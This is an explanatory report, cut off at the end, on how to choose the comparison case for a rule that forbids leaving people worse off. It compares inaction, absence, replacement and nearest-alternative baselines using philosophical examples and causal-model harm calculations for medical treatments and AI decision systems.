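# Choosing the counterfactual baseline for a no-harm rule: inaction, absence or the replacement actor

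## What a no-harm rule compares, and why the comparison must be chosen

A no-harm rule forbids an agent to leave someone worse off than that person would be in some comparison case. Such rules are old and common. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, cites the medical maxim "First, do no harm" and John Stuart Mill's principle that preventing harm to others is the only ground for exercising power over people against their will. He adds that tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries, requires a definite answer to whether a particular act harmed a particular person. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, also see a growing need for a legal and regulatory framework on when and how an autonomous system harms someone.

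Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, calls the comparison case a baseline. If both situations can be given a number, harm is how well the person does in the baseline minus how well they actually do. A positive result is a harm and a negative result is a benefit. The baseline number is usually harder to find, because an investigator can examine what happened but has to work out what would have happened.

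The comparison is separate for each person. Immerman gives the example of a candidate who makes a devastating point in a political debate, a single act that helps one person and harms another. Some philosophers define harm by more than comparison. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, counts someone as suffering a harm if they are either worse off or simply badly off. But a rule that forbids leaving people *worse* off needs a baseline to compare with.

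### Why "worse off than before" fails

The simplest baseline is the person's own earlier condition. Immerman grants that it is attractive because nobody has to speculate about events that never took place.

Immerman's counterexample is a patient whose disease makes him feel worse and worse. A doctor gives him a treatment that slows his decline but doesn't stop it. In an invented numerical version, his health is at 60 when treatment starts and falls to 40, but would have fallen to 20 without treatment. If we compare his health before and after treatment, the doctor harmed him by 20 points, but if we compare it with what it would have been without treatment, the doctor benefited him by 20. The second answer is clearly right, and a hospital that enforced a no-harm rule using the first comparison would have to stop treating anyone with a progressive illness.

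The before-and-after comparison goes wrong because the doctor intervened and the disease also advanced between the two measurements. Medical researchers avoid this mistake by comparing patients who got a treatment with patients who did not, so that both groups have the disease. Immerman concludes more generally that a good baseline holds external factors constant. The original disease is external to the treatment because it would have persisted either way. A second illness caused by the treatment is an effect of what the doctor did, so the baseline should leave it out.

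One possible repair is to keep the earlier condition as the baseline but count only the worsening that the agent caused. This handles the doctor, who did not cause the decline. Immerman rejects it with another case. A bystander pushes a pedestrian out of the path of a distracted driver, and the pedestrian falls and skins his knee. Although the bystander saved his life, she caused him to be worse off than he was a moment earlier, when he was happy and unhurt.

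"Harm" has two senses. Overall harm is harm on balance, after counting everything the act did for the person. Harm in one respect, or *pro tanto* harm, is some bad feature of the act, whatever else the act did. In an example from Carlson (2018), *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, someone who breaks your leg while saving your life has probably benefited you overall but harmed you in one respect. Harm in one respect still matters when the balance is good. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, points out that the invasiveness of life-saving surgery gives doctors a reason to develop equally effective treatments that don't cut the patient open. But a rule that forbade every harm in one respect would forbid the surgery and most injections. The calculations below concern overall harm.

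The historical comparison still has defenders. In *What it means for an event to harm*, Zhou (2024) holds that an event harms a person if and only if it causes that person to be worse off than before. Zhou means this as an account of harm in one respect, so the skinned knee example alone does not refute it.

### The counterfactual account and what it leaves open

Most philosophers who write about harm compare how a person fares after an act with how they would otherwise have fared, rather than with how they fared before. On the counterfactual comparative account, which Immerman describes as the most popular account of harm at present, an act harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off had the agent not done it. This gives the right answer about the doctor and the bystander. Carlson argues against the account but credits it with explaining why death can be a harm.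 On this account, an accident that kills someone tomorrow harms that person if the rest of their life would have been mostly good.

The phrase "had the agent not done it" removes one act without specifying what happens instead, and how the person fares in the baseline depends on what happens instead. Philosophers usually answer with the closest possible world, meaning the imagined course of events that differs as little as possible from the actual one apart from the missing act. This may not identify a single baseline, because several courses of events can be equally close.

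Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, give the example of Ruth, who is driving through woods and plans to toss a coin at the next junction. If it lands heads, she will turn right and very probably find treasure. If it lands tails, she will turn left, and a cruel gang will very probably kidnap and enslave her. She dies suddenly before she reaches the junction. If the life she missed would have had a value of 5 with the treasure and −5 with the gang, her death was either a harm of 5 or a benefit of 5, and neither result of the toss is closer to what actually happened. Pitcovski and Peet accept that much indeterminacy. They worry more about physical chance, because if the laws of nature are chancy, almost any event has some freakish alternative nearby in which the person does terribly or wonderfully, and the range of possible answers becomes very wide. Someone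 applying a no-harm rule has to reach a verdict, so they can't leave the question open as a philosopher can.

### Four baselines

There are several ways to fill the gap, and they are different enough to need separate names:

- In the *inaction baseline*, the agent is present but does nothing.
- In the *absence baseline*, the agent is not there at all and its place stays empty.
- In the *replacement baseline*, the agent is not there and the likeliest substitute acts in its place.
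- In the *nearest-alternative baseline*, the agent does whatever it would most likely have done instead of the act.

A writer can also use a *duty-based baseline*, which compares the agent with one that did what it owed and no more. Unlike the other four baselines, which describe events, this one depends on a prior view of what the agent owed.

The nearest-alternative baseline stays closest to ordinary talk of what "would have happened", but it has the serious defect of counting some cruel acts as benefits. In a case Hanna discusses, an enraged basketball coach chokes a man named Phil. Without the techniques he learned in anger-management classes, the coach would have dismembered him. Measured against what the coach would otherwise have done, the choking benefits Phil. Eggleston, who defends the counterfactual account on other readings, finds this result preposterous and shows that the problem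 is general. The more malevolent an agent is, the worse its likely alternatives are, and the more of its cruel acts count as benefits. A benevolent agent's good acts, meanwhile, count as harms when the agent would otherwise have done something even better.

Carlson adds a problem that does not depend on the agent's character. In the example, four dartboards pay $1,000, $100, $2,000 and nothing. In one case, a thrower hits the $1,000 board but would otherwise have hit the $2,000 board. In another, she hits the $100 board but would otherwise have aimed at the board that pays nothing. If the baseline is what she would otherwise have done, the first throw is a harm of $1,000 and the second is a benefit of $100. If the winnings go to somebody else, a no-harm rule with this baseline forbids her to win that person $1,000 and permits her to win them $100. Thieme, in *The Question-Centered Account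 of Harm and Benefit*, traces such failures to judging every act by the same criterion, when only some of the alternatives are relevant to the question being asked.

The result can also depend on how we describe the act. If the act is choking Phil, he would have been dismembered without it, but if the act is hurting Phil, he would have been left alone. Hanna prefers the broader description when the agent acts freely, and identifies it by the agent's more fundamental intention, which here is to hurt Phil.

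### The hundred buttons

For his 2020 book *Morality by Degrees*, the philosopher Alastair Norcross devised a case that lets us compare the baselines by arithmetic. A scientist has wired a victim to a machine with one hundred buttons, numbered 0 to 99. If nobody presses a button within thirty seconds, the victim suffers excruciating agony. Button 99 causes slightly less suffering, button 98 slightly less again, and so on down to button 0, which causes none. The scientist is about to watch the victim suffer the maximum when a visitor, whom Norcross calls Agent, happens to walk in, and he hands her the controls in her honour. She may press any button or none, and she presses 99.

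If each step counts as one unit, the victim's suffering is 100 when no button is pressed and *n* when button *n* is pressed. Agent's act leaves the victim at 99. He would have been at 100 if she had sat still, and also if she had never walked in, because the scientist would have let the thirty seconds run out. Pressing 99 is therefore a benefit of 1 on both the inaction baseline and the absence baseline. Norcross finds that verdict unacceptable and Eggleston accepts it. More generally, pressing button *n* is a benefit of 100 − *n*, which is above zero for every button, so a no-harm rule with either baseline permits all hundred of them.

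Under the nearest-alternative baseline, we can't tell whether Agent did harm until we know what she would otherwise have done. She did a harm of 1 if she would have pressed 98, but produced a benefit of 1 if she would have pressed nothing.

In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, a reply to Eggleston, Norcross (2025) adds a second visitor, Back-Up, who is nearby and wanders off only on seeing Agent at the control panel. Had Agent not been there, the scientist would have offered Back-Up the choice, and Back-Up would have pressed 0. Pressing 99 is still a benefit of 1 compared with Agent being present but idle, because Back-Up would still have left and the victim would have suffered at 100. But it is a harm of 99 compared with Agent never having come, because the victim would then not have suffered at all.

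Norcross labels this second comparison "absence from the scene", but in the terms defined above it is replacement, because somebody else has filled the vacancy. The two are easy to confuse, since imagining an agent gone normally includes imagining what would have followed, such as the arrival of a substitute. The absence baseline stipulates that the place stays empty even if someone would in fact have taken it. In the Back-Up case, this stipulation makes a difference of 100 units. With Back-Up excluded as well, the victim is back at 100, and pressing 99 is a benefit of 1. Norcross endorses neither comparison, because he thinks the conversation in which people discuss an act helps to settle what they should compare it with. His case does show that a rule worded only as "if the agent had not been there" is incomplete, because it doesn't specify whether someone else takes the agent's place.

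In both versions, inaction and true absence still give the same result. A further variant, invented for this report and not found in Norcross, gives a different result for each of the three baselines. The machine now arms itself only when somebody sits down in front of it, so the victim is safe while the chair is empty. Once someone sits down, the thirty seconds start and the old scale applies. Agent sits down and presses 70. If she had not come, a substitute would have sat down and pressed 50.

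| Baseline | What happens instead | Victim's suffering | Verdict on pressing 70 | Buttons a no-harm rule would permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | Agent sits in the chair and presses nothing | 100 | Benefit of 30 | All of them |
| Absence | The chair stays empty | 0 | Harm of 70 | Only 0 |
| Replacement | The substitute sits down and presses 50 | 50 | Harm of 20 | 0 to 50 |

The victim's suffering, the wiring of the machine and the substitute's plans are the same under all three baselines, yet the rule permits a hundred buttons, fifty-one or one, depending on which baseline it uses. The baselines also disagree about an agent who has sat down and then freezes. On the inaction baseline she has done no harm, because she has done what the baseline describes. On the absence baseline she has done a harm of 100, and on the replacement baseline 50.

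The result in the first row depends on when inaction begins, because Agent both sat down and pressed. The table counts inaction from after she is seated. If it began when she walked into the room, "doing nothing" would include not sitting down, the machine would never arm itself, and the inaction baseline would give a harm of 70, as the absence baseline does. Immerman's version of inaction covers the same period as the act being judged. That convention is workable, but someone still has to decide which act is being judged.

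### What the writer of a rule has to settle

Anyone who writes "worse off than they would otherwise have been" into a rule has to answer several questions that the phrase leaves open.

- Does the agent stay and do nothing, leave an empty place, give way to a substitute, or do the next thing it was inclined to do?
- How literally does "nothing" apply? Immerman notes that a person who merely breathes in a shared room uses up a little of everyone else's oxygen. "Nothing" could mean virtually nothing, or it could mean neither helping nor harming, which brings the word "harm" back into its own test.
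- At what moment does the baseline part ways with what actually happened?
- If a substitute takes over, who is it, and what evidence would show how that substitute would have acted?
- Where several outcomes were about equally likely, as with Ruth's coin, does the comparison use one of them, an average, or the worst?
- Does the rule cover overall harm only, or also harm in one respect? And is there a minimum size? Hanna suggests that a defender of the counterfactual account could count only losses above a certain amount.
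- Under what description does the act drop out of the story: this choking, or any hurting at all?
- Who gives the answers, and does that person give them before the agent acts or afterwards?

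## Writing the rule so that harm can be calculated

Even when a rule names its baseline, researchers can't tell from outcome records alone how each person would have fared under that baseline, because nobody observes the same patient both treated and untreated. To calculate harm, they therefore use a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each variable depends on its causes.

### From a causal model to a counterfactual

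*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but everyone who dies on treatment 1 would have died without it, whereas treatment 2 kills some people who would have recovered on their own.

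The model contains an action, an outcome and three background factors that vary independently from patient to patient. Half of all patients are robust, meaning they recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Under the model's equations, an untreated patient survives if robust, a patient on treatment 1 survives if robust or not resistant, and a patient on treatment 2 survives if not allergic. Anyone who knows a patient's three factors can therefore work out what each treatment would do, and 100 typical patients divide as follows.

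| Type of patient | Number | Untreated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, not allergic | 40 | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Robust, allergic | 10 | Survives | Survives | Dies |
| Not robust, not resistant, not allergic | 24 | Dies | Survives | Survives |
| Not robust, not resistant, allergic | 6 | Dies | Survives | Dies |
| Not robust, resistant, not allergic | 16 | Dies | Dies | Survives |
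| Not robust, resistant, allergic | 4 | Dies | Dies | Dies |

To get a counterfactual from the model, we first use what happened to narrow down the background factors. We then replace the actual action with the baseline action, keep the background factors the same, and run the equations again. Suppose a patient dies after treatment 2. She must be allergic, so she is one of 20 patients in the table. Of those 20, 10 would have survived untreated, so the probability that she would have lived without treatment is one half.

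### Expected harm, symbol by symbol

Richens and colleagues turn the counterfactual comparative account into a formula. For a discrete set of outcomes, the harm done by an action is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y′ that the baseline might have produced.

- a is the action the agent took, and ā is the default action that serves as the baseline.
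- x is the context, meaning relevant facts that the action could not influence, such as the patient's medical history.
- y is the actual outcome, and Y(ā) is the outcome that the default action would have produced.
- U is the affected person's utility, a number for how well off they are.
- P is the probability, given everything that did happen, that the default action would have led to y′. The causal model supplies it.
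- max{0, …} keeps the difference if the person would have been better off under the default action, and replaces it with zero otherwise.

If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, the harm to the patient who died after treatment 2, compared with no treatment, is ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5. A doctor deciding beforehand needs the expected harm, the average of h over the action's possible outcomes. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero.

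Reversing the subtraction gives expected benefit, and Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.30 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.40 and a harm of 0.10. Benefit minus harm is 0.30 for both, so an agent that only maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. To break the tie, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is the agent's harm aversion. The agent then accepts an extra unit of expected harm only if it brings at least 1 + λ units of extra benefit.

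Harm aversion is different from ordinary caution. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an $80 investment for a user called Alice, with an expected return of $100 and considerable risk. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to twenty, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever Alice would have received. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, although Alice could only gain from it, and a sufficiently risk-averse one cancels the investment. Such an assistant treats the market's swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, makes the trade if λ is above about 12. Below that it multiplies the investment by twenty, so harm aversion protects Alice only if λ is high enough.

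This problem is provably general. For any objective that depends only on the action, the context and the observed outcome, under fairly mild conditions, the environment can change so that an agent pursuing that objective does needless harm. Harm is needless here if some alternative would do less expected harm without lowering expected utility. A rule that sets only an acceptable death rate has the same weakness, since both treatments comply with it equally well.

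### Changing the default reverses the ranking

Richens and colleagues leave the choice of ā to the practitioner and don't claim to derive it. They treat it as part of the question, just as a researcher measuring a drug's effect must first say whether the comparison is a placebo or another drug. The table of patients below shows how much the calculated harm depends on this choice. They work out the first row for the two treatments, and the other rows follow from the same equations.

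| Default action | Expected harm of no treatment | Expected harm of treatment 1 | Expected harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

If the default is no treatment, treatment 2 is more harmful than treatment 1. If the default is treatment 2, treatment 1 is more harmful, because 16 in 100 patients die on it who would have survived on treatment 2. The two drugs have the same expected utility, so any positive amount of harm aversion makes the agent prescribe treatment 1 in the first case and treatment 2 in the second, even though the drugs and patients are the same.

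The first row is an inaction baseline. If the most likely substitute doctor would have prescribed treatment 2, the last row is a replacement baseline. A hospital would then be choosing that row, perhaps without noticing, if it told its software to leave nobody worse off than the usual doctor would have.

Some researchers compare actions in pairs instead of against a fixed default. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a person is harmed if the action that performs better on average gives them a worse outcome than the other action would have. The harm rate is the proportion of people harmed in this way. For treatment 2 against no treatment, it is 10%, as before. But the definition doesn't apply when the two treatments are compared with each other, because they do equally well on average and so neither is the better action.

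Comparing treatments in pairs can also produce a circular ranking. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes three tuberculosis treatments of which B is less harmful than A, C is less harmful than B, but C is more harmful than A. A clinician could not defend any choice among them on grounds of harm. Sawant and Stensrud prefer a definition based on expected utility, which always produces a consistent ranking. But it would rate treatments 1 and 2 as equal, losing the distinction the counterfactual definition is meant to capture. Comparing every treatment with a single fixed default also prevents circles, because each treatment then gets one number, but somebody has to justify the default.

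### The drug-dose experiment

Richens and colleagues tried their method on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using data from a published meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials in schizoaffective patients. The model predicts the improvement in a patient's symptoms as θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε, where a is the daily dose in milligrams, f is a smooth curve that lets the benefit level off at higher doses, and ε is noise. The coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ vary randomly to represent differences in how people respond. Utility was the improvement in symptoms, and the default action was a dose of zero.

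The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ set to 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. The authors also report that a dose below 19.3 mg can cut expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the treatment effect. Their published parameters imply that this 90% reduction occurs at about 16.3 mg, and that the 17.3 mg dose cuts expected harm by about 77% while giving up just under 1% of the effect.

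These are large percentages of a small quantity. On the same parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, against an average improvement of about 10.4 points, so it takes a λ as large as 100 to move the dose by 2 mg. The authors consider a large λ appropriate in medicine. The experiment also counts a patient as harmed only if their symptoms improve less than they would have at zero dose. The utility function leaves out side effects that don't change these symptoms. The experiment shows that harm can feasibly be calculated and that the last bit of benefit can bring a proportionally large increase in harm, but it doesn't establish a safe dose of aripiprazole.

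### A default utility and a test of causation

Beckers and colleagues set a default *utility* instead of a default action, that is, a level of welfare below which a bad outcome can count as harm. On their definition, an act harms a person if two conditions hold:

- The person's actual utility is below the default utility.
- The act, rather than some alternative act, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

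"Caused" has a technical meaning here. The simplest test of causation is whether the outcome would have been different without the act. Beckers and colleagues use a more permissive test, actual causation, in which the investigator may hold some other facts fixed at their actual values while changing the act.

We need to hold some facts fixed when a second threat would have caused the same harm if the first had not. In a case from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died even without the heart attack, so the simple test finds no harm. But the cannonball did not kill him. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

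In a more practical case, an autonomous car detects a stationary car ahead that it will hit in 8 seconds, but its design allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. It steers into the safety fence and injures him. Beckers and colleagues give Bob a utility of 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car. With a default utility of 1, the car harmed Bob. It did not *strictly* harm him, because strict harm has a third condition, that the alternative act would not have left him worse off. Doing nothing would have left him worse off. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. If that option belongs in the model and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. Under the definition by Richens and colleagues, steering into the fence is a benefit of 0.5 if the default is doing nothing and a harm of 0.5 if the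 default is alerting Bob.

Each definition handles some cases better than the other. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes a medication that causes a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If the default action is to follow the clinical guidelines, and the doctor followed them, the act and the default are identical, so the harm is zero. Measuring harm against a default utility avoids this result, because the patient still ends up below the default. Richens and colleagues answer that no act is harmful compared with itself, and that the default should be no treatment if the aim is to measure the harm done by the drug. They are right, but this doesn't help a patient whose hospital has already written "guideline treatment" into its rule as the default.

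The definition by Beckers and colleagues can miss a harm. Richens and colleagues describe a thief, Alice, who steals from Bob, after which a colleague takes pity on Bob and gives him the same amount. If the default utility is the money Bob had before the theft, he does not end up below it, so the definition finds no harm in the theft. The permissive test of causation can also blame too many people. Suppose an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier, and another would have killed him if the officer had tried to rescue him. The soldier dies either way, but if we hold fixed that the second sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have saved him, so the officer counts as having harmed him.

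The definitions also differ in how harm can be computed from them. The default-action definition gives an amount of harm and works with continuous quantities such as doses. The definition by Beckers and colleagues gives a yes or no, although they have a separate quantitative account. Applying the yes-or-no definition means checking every alternative act and every set of facts that could be held fixed. They accept that this is intractable in general but expect real disputes to need only small models. They also offer no general method for setting the default utility, and they regard the room for disagreement as an advantage. For example, whether a waiter who gets no tip has been harmed may depend on whether the restaurant is in the United States or Europe.

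Richens and colleagues can also deal with a second threat by counting only the effects that travel along chosen causal paths. Suppose Bob has $2, and Alice steals $1, which prevents a better thief, Eve, from stealing both. If we count all effects, Alice left Bob $1 better off than he would have been. If we block the path through Eve's decision, Alice harmed Bob by $1. They then show that the same equations describe a woman who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture, a case where they think the total effect is the relevant one. The equations therefore don't determine which paths to count. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller a good deal of freedom to tailor the result.

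### What trials and behaviour reveal

All of these calculations need a causal model, which trials alone don't provide. Suppose we know only that half of patients survive untreated and that 80% survive on each of treatments 1 and 2. The 20% who die on a treatment might all have lived without it, or none of them might, so the expected harm of each treatment could be anywhere from 0 to 0.20. We could calculate the figures of 0 and 0.10 only because we knew how the treatments work, and for the 0.10 we also assumed that allergy and robustness are unrelated. When the model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit in place of the harm. This is cautious, but it gives both treatments 0.20, so it doesn't help us choose the safer one.

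A similar limit applies to an investigator who wants to know how much harm an AI system *expected* to do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the system uses some internal causal model to choose its actions, that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are accurate, and that every outcome is either good or bad. Let D be the proportion of good outcomes after the system's decision and B the proportion after the baseline decision. The argument in their proof implies that the harm the system expects lies between max{0, B − D} and min{B, 1 − D}. The theorem as printed gives different bounds, which must be wrong because they can assign positive harm to a decision that never turns out badly.

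For treatment 2 against no treatment, D is 0.8 and B is 0.5, so the range is again 0 to 0.20. A system that picks the decision with the best average result will always have D at least as large as B, so the lower limit is zero. For enforcement, this means that however long investigators watch such a system, its behaviour will remain consistent with the belief that it harms nobody relative to the baseline. They can put an upper limit on the harm it expected, but they need evidence about its internal model to show that it expected any. Bellot and colleagues similarly conclude that safety depends on designing or inferring these models and not only on observing what systems do.

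### The items a written rule must fix

The text of a rule has to specify each input to the calculation. The utility need not be the affected person's own. Beckers and colleagues suggest that a parent's view of welfare might be the right one for deciding whether a child who gets no ice cream has been harmed. An absence baseline needs more than a new value for ā, because absence is not one of the actions available to an agent that is present. The modeller has to add a variable for the agent's presence and equations for what other people do when the agent is absent. The modeller can then keep the agent's place empty by blocking the path through a substitute's decision, or let the substitute fill it by leaving that path open.

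The starting time determines which facts belong to the context and which are effects of the act. Agents that act repeatedly need another convention, because each decision changes the situation for the next one.

The right-hand column below gives invented wording for a system that recommends drug doses.

| Item | Where it enters the calculation | Example wording |
|---|---|---|
| Whose welfare counts, and what it includes | The utility U | Each patient separately, counting symptoms and side effects |
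| Which acts are removed, and what takes their place | The default ā, and a variable for presence if the agent is to be absent | The system's recommendation, replaced by no drug |
| From what time | The division between the context x and the outcome y | From the moment the system issues the recommendation |
| What is held constant | The context, the background factors and any blocked paths | The patient's illness and history, but not the doctor's later decisions |
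| How uncertainty is treated | The model behind P, the averaging over outcomes and the harm aversion λ | Expected harm under a named model, or the upper limit where no model is agreed, with λ stated in advance |

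## Doing nothing as the baseline

For a system that recommends drug doses, doing nothing obviously means recommending no drug. But most agents have several ways of doing nothing, which can leave the person affected in very different conditions. A rule with an inaction baseline therefore has to specify what the agent does while idle and how long it stays idle.

### What the idle agent does

The simplest way to define doing nothing is as bodily stillness, and Norcross presumes that an inactive agent is an immobile one. Stillness is easy to observe, but it isn't always harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett in which a man is sitting on a woman's chest and she will suffocate unless he makes some movement. A no-harm rule that uses his stillness as the baseline permits him to sit there until she dies.

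Immerman uses a narrower description, in which the agent does nothing *to the person whose harm is in question*. He imagines an agent who bops him on the shoulder and would otherwise have pulled his hair. If the agent had left him alone, they would have pestered the person in the next seat. The baseline is then the world in which the agent pesters that other person, not one in which the agent sits motionless. This handles the man on the woman's chest, because he can't press on her while doing nothing to her. But it requires predicting what the agent would have done to everyone else, since that may also affect the person whose harm is in question.

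Immerman also allows the looser reading, "doing virtually nothing". That reading needs a threshold, and a threshold applied person by person can miss an act that takes a negligible amount from each of a million people.

Immerman's baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing for as long as the act lasted. In one of his examples, a man poisons your drink, changes his mind and knocks the glass out of your hand, injuring you slightly. If we judge only the knock, doing nothing means letting you drink the poison, so the knock is a benefit. If we judge the poisoning and the knock together, doing nothing means leaving you with a clean drink, so you have suffered a small harm. Whether Batman harms Robin by giving him golf clubs and then taking them back also depends on the period we choose.

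Even a full description of the idle agent settles only the agent's part of the baseline. Wingårdh (2026), in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, argues that in most standard cases of harm it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that he would not have been. Specifying "nothing" removes one source of this indeterminacy by settling what the agent would have done instead. How everyone and everything else would have behaved remains uncertain, and a rule can deal with that only by using probabilities.

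### Removing the act, the agency or the agent

Philosophers worked on this baseline earlier, while trying to distinguish doing harm from allowing it. Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* lists Alan Donagan, Shelly Kagan and Bennett among those who discussed similar accounts. They mostly tested for the difference by imagining something taken away and asking whether the harm would still have happened. If it would, the agent allowed the harm, and if not, the agent did it.

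Under Kagan's simplest test, as Fiona Woollard reports in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, an agent does harm rather than allowing it if the victim would have been better off had the agent never existed. Kagan, who wants to discredit the distinction, supplies the counterexample. A king's younger son squanders his inheritance and starves when his elder brother, now king, refuses him food. The king only allows this death. But had he never existed, the younger brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so under the test the refusal wrongly counts as doing harm. Woollard points out that the younger brother would still have starved if the king had merely been temporarily unable to act.

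Donagan's test removes the agent's agency but leaves the body in place. It asks whether the outcome would still have happened if the agent had let events run their natural course. The Stanford entry suggests imagining the agent asleep or in a trance, which is different from imagining the agent motionless. In another of Bennett's examples, Henry has a muscle spasm that would jerk his hand onto an alarm button if he didn't restrain it. Without his agency, the alarm goes off. On Donagan's test, Henry therefore kept the alarm silent, though intuitively he only refrained from setting it off. Frances Howard-Snyder describes the reverse problem in the 2002 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. A man wakes to see a rock rolling towards him, realises that it will kill some children if he dodges, and braces himself to stop it. If he had stayed asleep, his body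 would have stopped it anyway, so on Donagan's test he merely allowed the rock to stop. Machines raise the same problem because a crane that loses power may drop a load that a motionless crane would have held.

Kagan also considers a baseline that removes only the agent's particular reaction. Suppose a bystander refuses to save a swimmer, Maude, and she drowns. Without his refusal, she would have lived. On this baseline, every failure to help counts as doing harm, so the distinction between doing and allowing harm disappears. The same happens under any rule that removes the act without specifying what replaces it.

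Bennett's main test, in *Negation and Abstention*, compares the agent's behaviour with all the ways the agent could have moved, without removing anything from the situation. In one story, a man pushes a vehicle and it rolls over a cliff. Very few of his possible movements would have destroyed the vehicle, so Bennett concludes that he made it fall. In another, the vehicle is already rolling and the man fails to put a rock in its path. Nearly all of his possible movements would have led to its destruction, so Bennett concludes that he allowed it to fall.

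Stillness has no special status on this test. Bennett imagines Henry in a room full of metallic dust, which will settle and close an electric circuit if he keeps still for two minutes. Nearly any movement would prevent this, so Bennett holds that Henry makes the circuit close by keeping still. He admits that hardly anybody agrees. He suspects that people treat stillness as neutral because, in most real situations, standing still has the same result as doing almost anything else. If he is right, stillness is a reasonable baseline in ordinary circumstances but a poor one in unusual cases, such as when the agent is already sitting on someone's chest.

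### Immerman's "worse than nothing" account

On Immerman's *worse than nothing account*, an act harms a person if and only if it leaves that person worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them.

Immerman argues mainly that a baseline should be neutral. Otherwise, a lesser injury can look like a benefit when compared with a worse one, and a small favour can look like a harm when compared with a larger one. The nearest-alternative baseline leads to both mistakes. Immerman also wants neutrality to have no moral content, since a person can have a duty to harm someone. He notes that a police officer who answers a complaint with "I didn't do anything to him" seems to be denying the harm rather than excusing it.

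The table compares his verdicts with those of the nearest-alternative baseline. It begins with Norcross's example in which an attacker chokes Phil.

| Act | What the agent would otherwise have done | Nearest-alternative verdict | If the agent had done nothing | Inaction verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight chokes Phil | Dismembered him | Benefit | Phil goes about his business | Harm |
| A man cheers up a sad friend with kind words | Offered her a meal out, which would have cheered her up more | Harm | She stays sad | Benefit |
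| Batman keeps golf clubs he meant to give Robin | Given them to Robin | Harm | Robin has no clubs | No harm |
| Batman gives those clubs to the Joker | Given them to Robin | Harm | Robin has no clubs | No harm |

Some defenders of the counterfactual account reply to the third case that Batman doesn't act when he keeps the clubs, so there is no act to call harmful. Immerman adds the fourth case to block this reply, because handing the clubs to the Joker is plainly an act. On his account, Batman fails to benefit Robin in both cases.

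Immerman also has an answer to Hanna, who avoids the wrong verdict about Phil by removing the coach's intention to hurt him. Suppose the coach is under the delusion that hitting people with a baseball bat improves their character. If he hadn't meant to hurt Phil, he would have hit him with the bat to help him, which would have been worse than the choking. The choking is then harmless on Hanna's account, but it is still a harm on Immerman's, because neither the coach's plans for Phil nor his theories about character affect how Phil would fare if left alone. The inaction baseline's clearest advantage for a rule is that a vicious agent can't excuse an injury by pointing to a worse one it had in mind.

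### Neglect

Immerman's reasoning about the golf clubs gives an unwelcome result in a parallel case. Suppose Bob adopts a dog and neglects it. Neglecting the dog is a way of doing nothing to it, so Bob does it no harm on the inaction baseline.

Immerman accepts this and holds that neglect can be very wrong without being a harm. His view requires only that harming is worse than failing to benefit *when other things are equal*, and they often aren't. Someone who lets a child drown because he doesn't care behaves far worse than someone who accidentally steps on a stranger's foot, though only the second does harm. He suggests that neglect is among the worst failures to benefit because it usually involves great suffering and a broken obligation. He also notes that the nearest-alternative baseline can do worse here, since it counts neglecting the dog as a benefit if the owner would otherwise have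 abused it.

Measuring harm against doing nothing is a reasonable way to define the word, but it leaves a no-harm rule with a large loophole. A carer who gives a helpless patient no food complies with the rule, and one who gives half the necessary food counts as having provided a benefit. The duty to feed the patient has to come from outside the no-harm rule.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bennett rejects the claim that an idle agent is no more responsible for what happens than an absent one, which might be used to defend the loophole. If a person is present and could have prevented an outcome, it is a consequence of how they chose to use their agency, whereas what happens in their absence is no evidence of how they used it. An inaction baseline measures how the patient would have fared without the carer's help, but it doesn't establish whether the carer was free to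 withhold that help.

### The dispute over button 99

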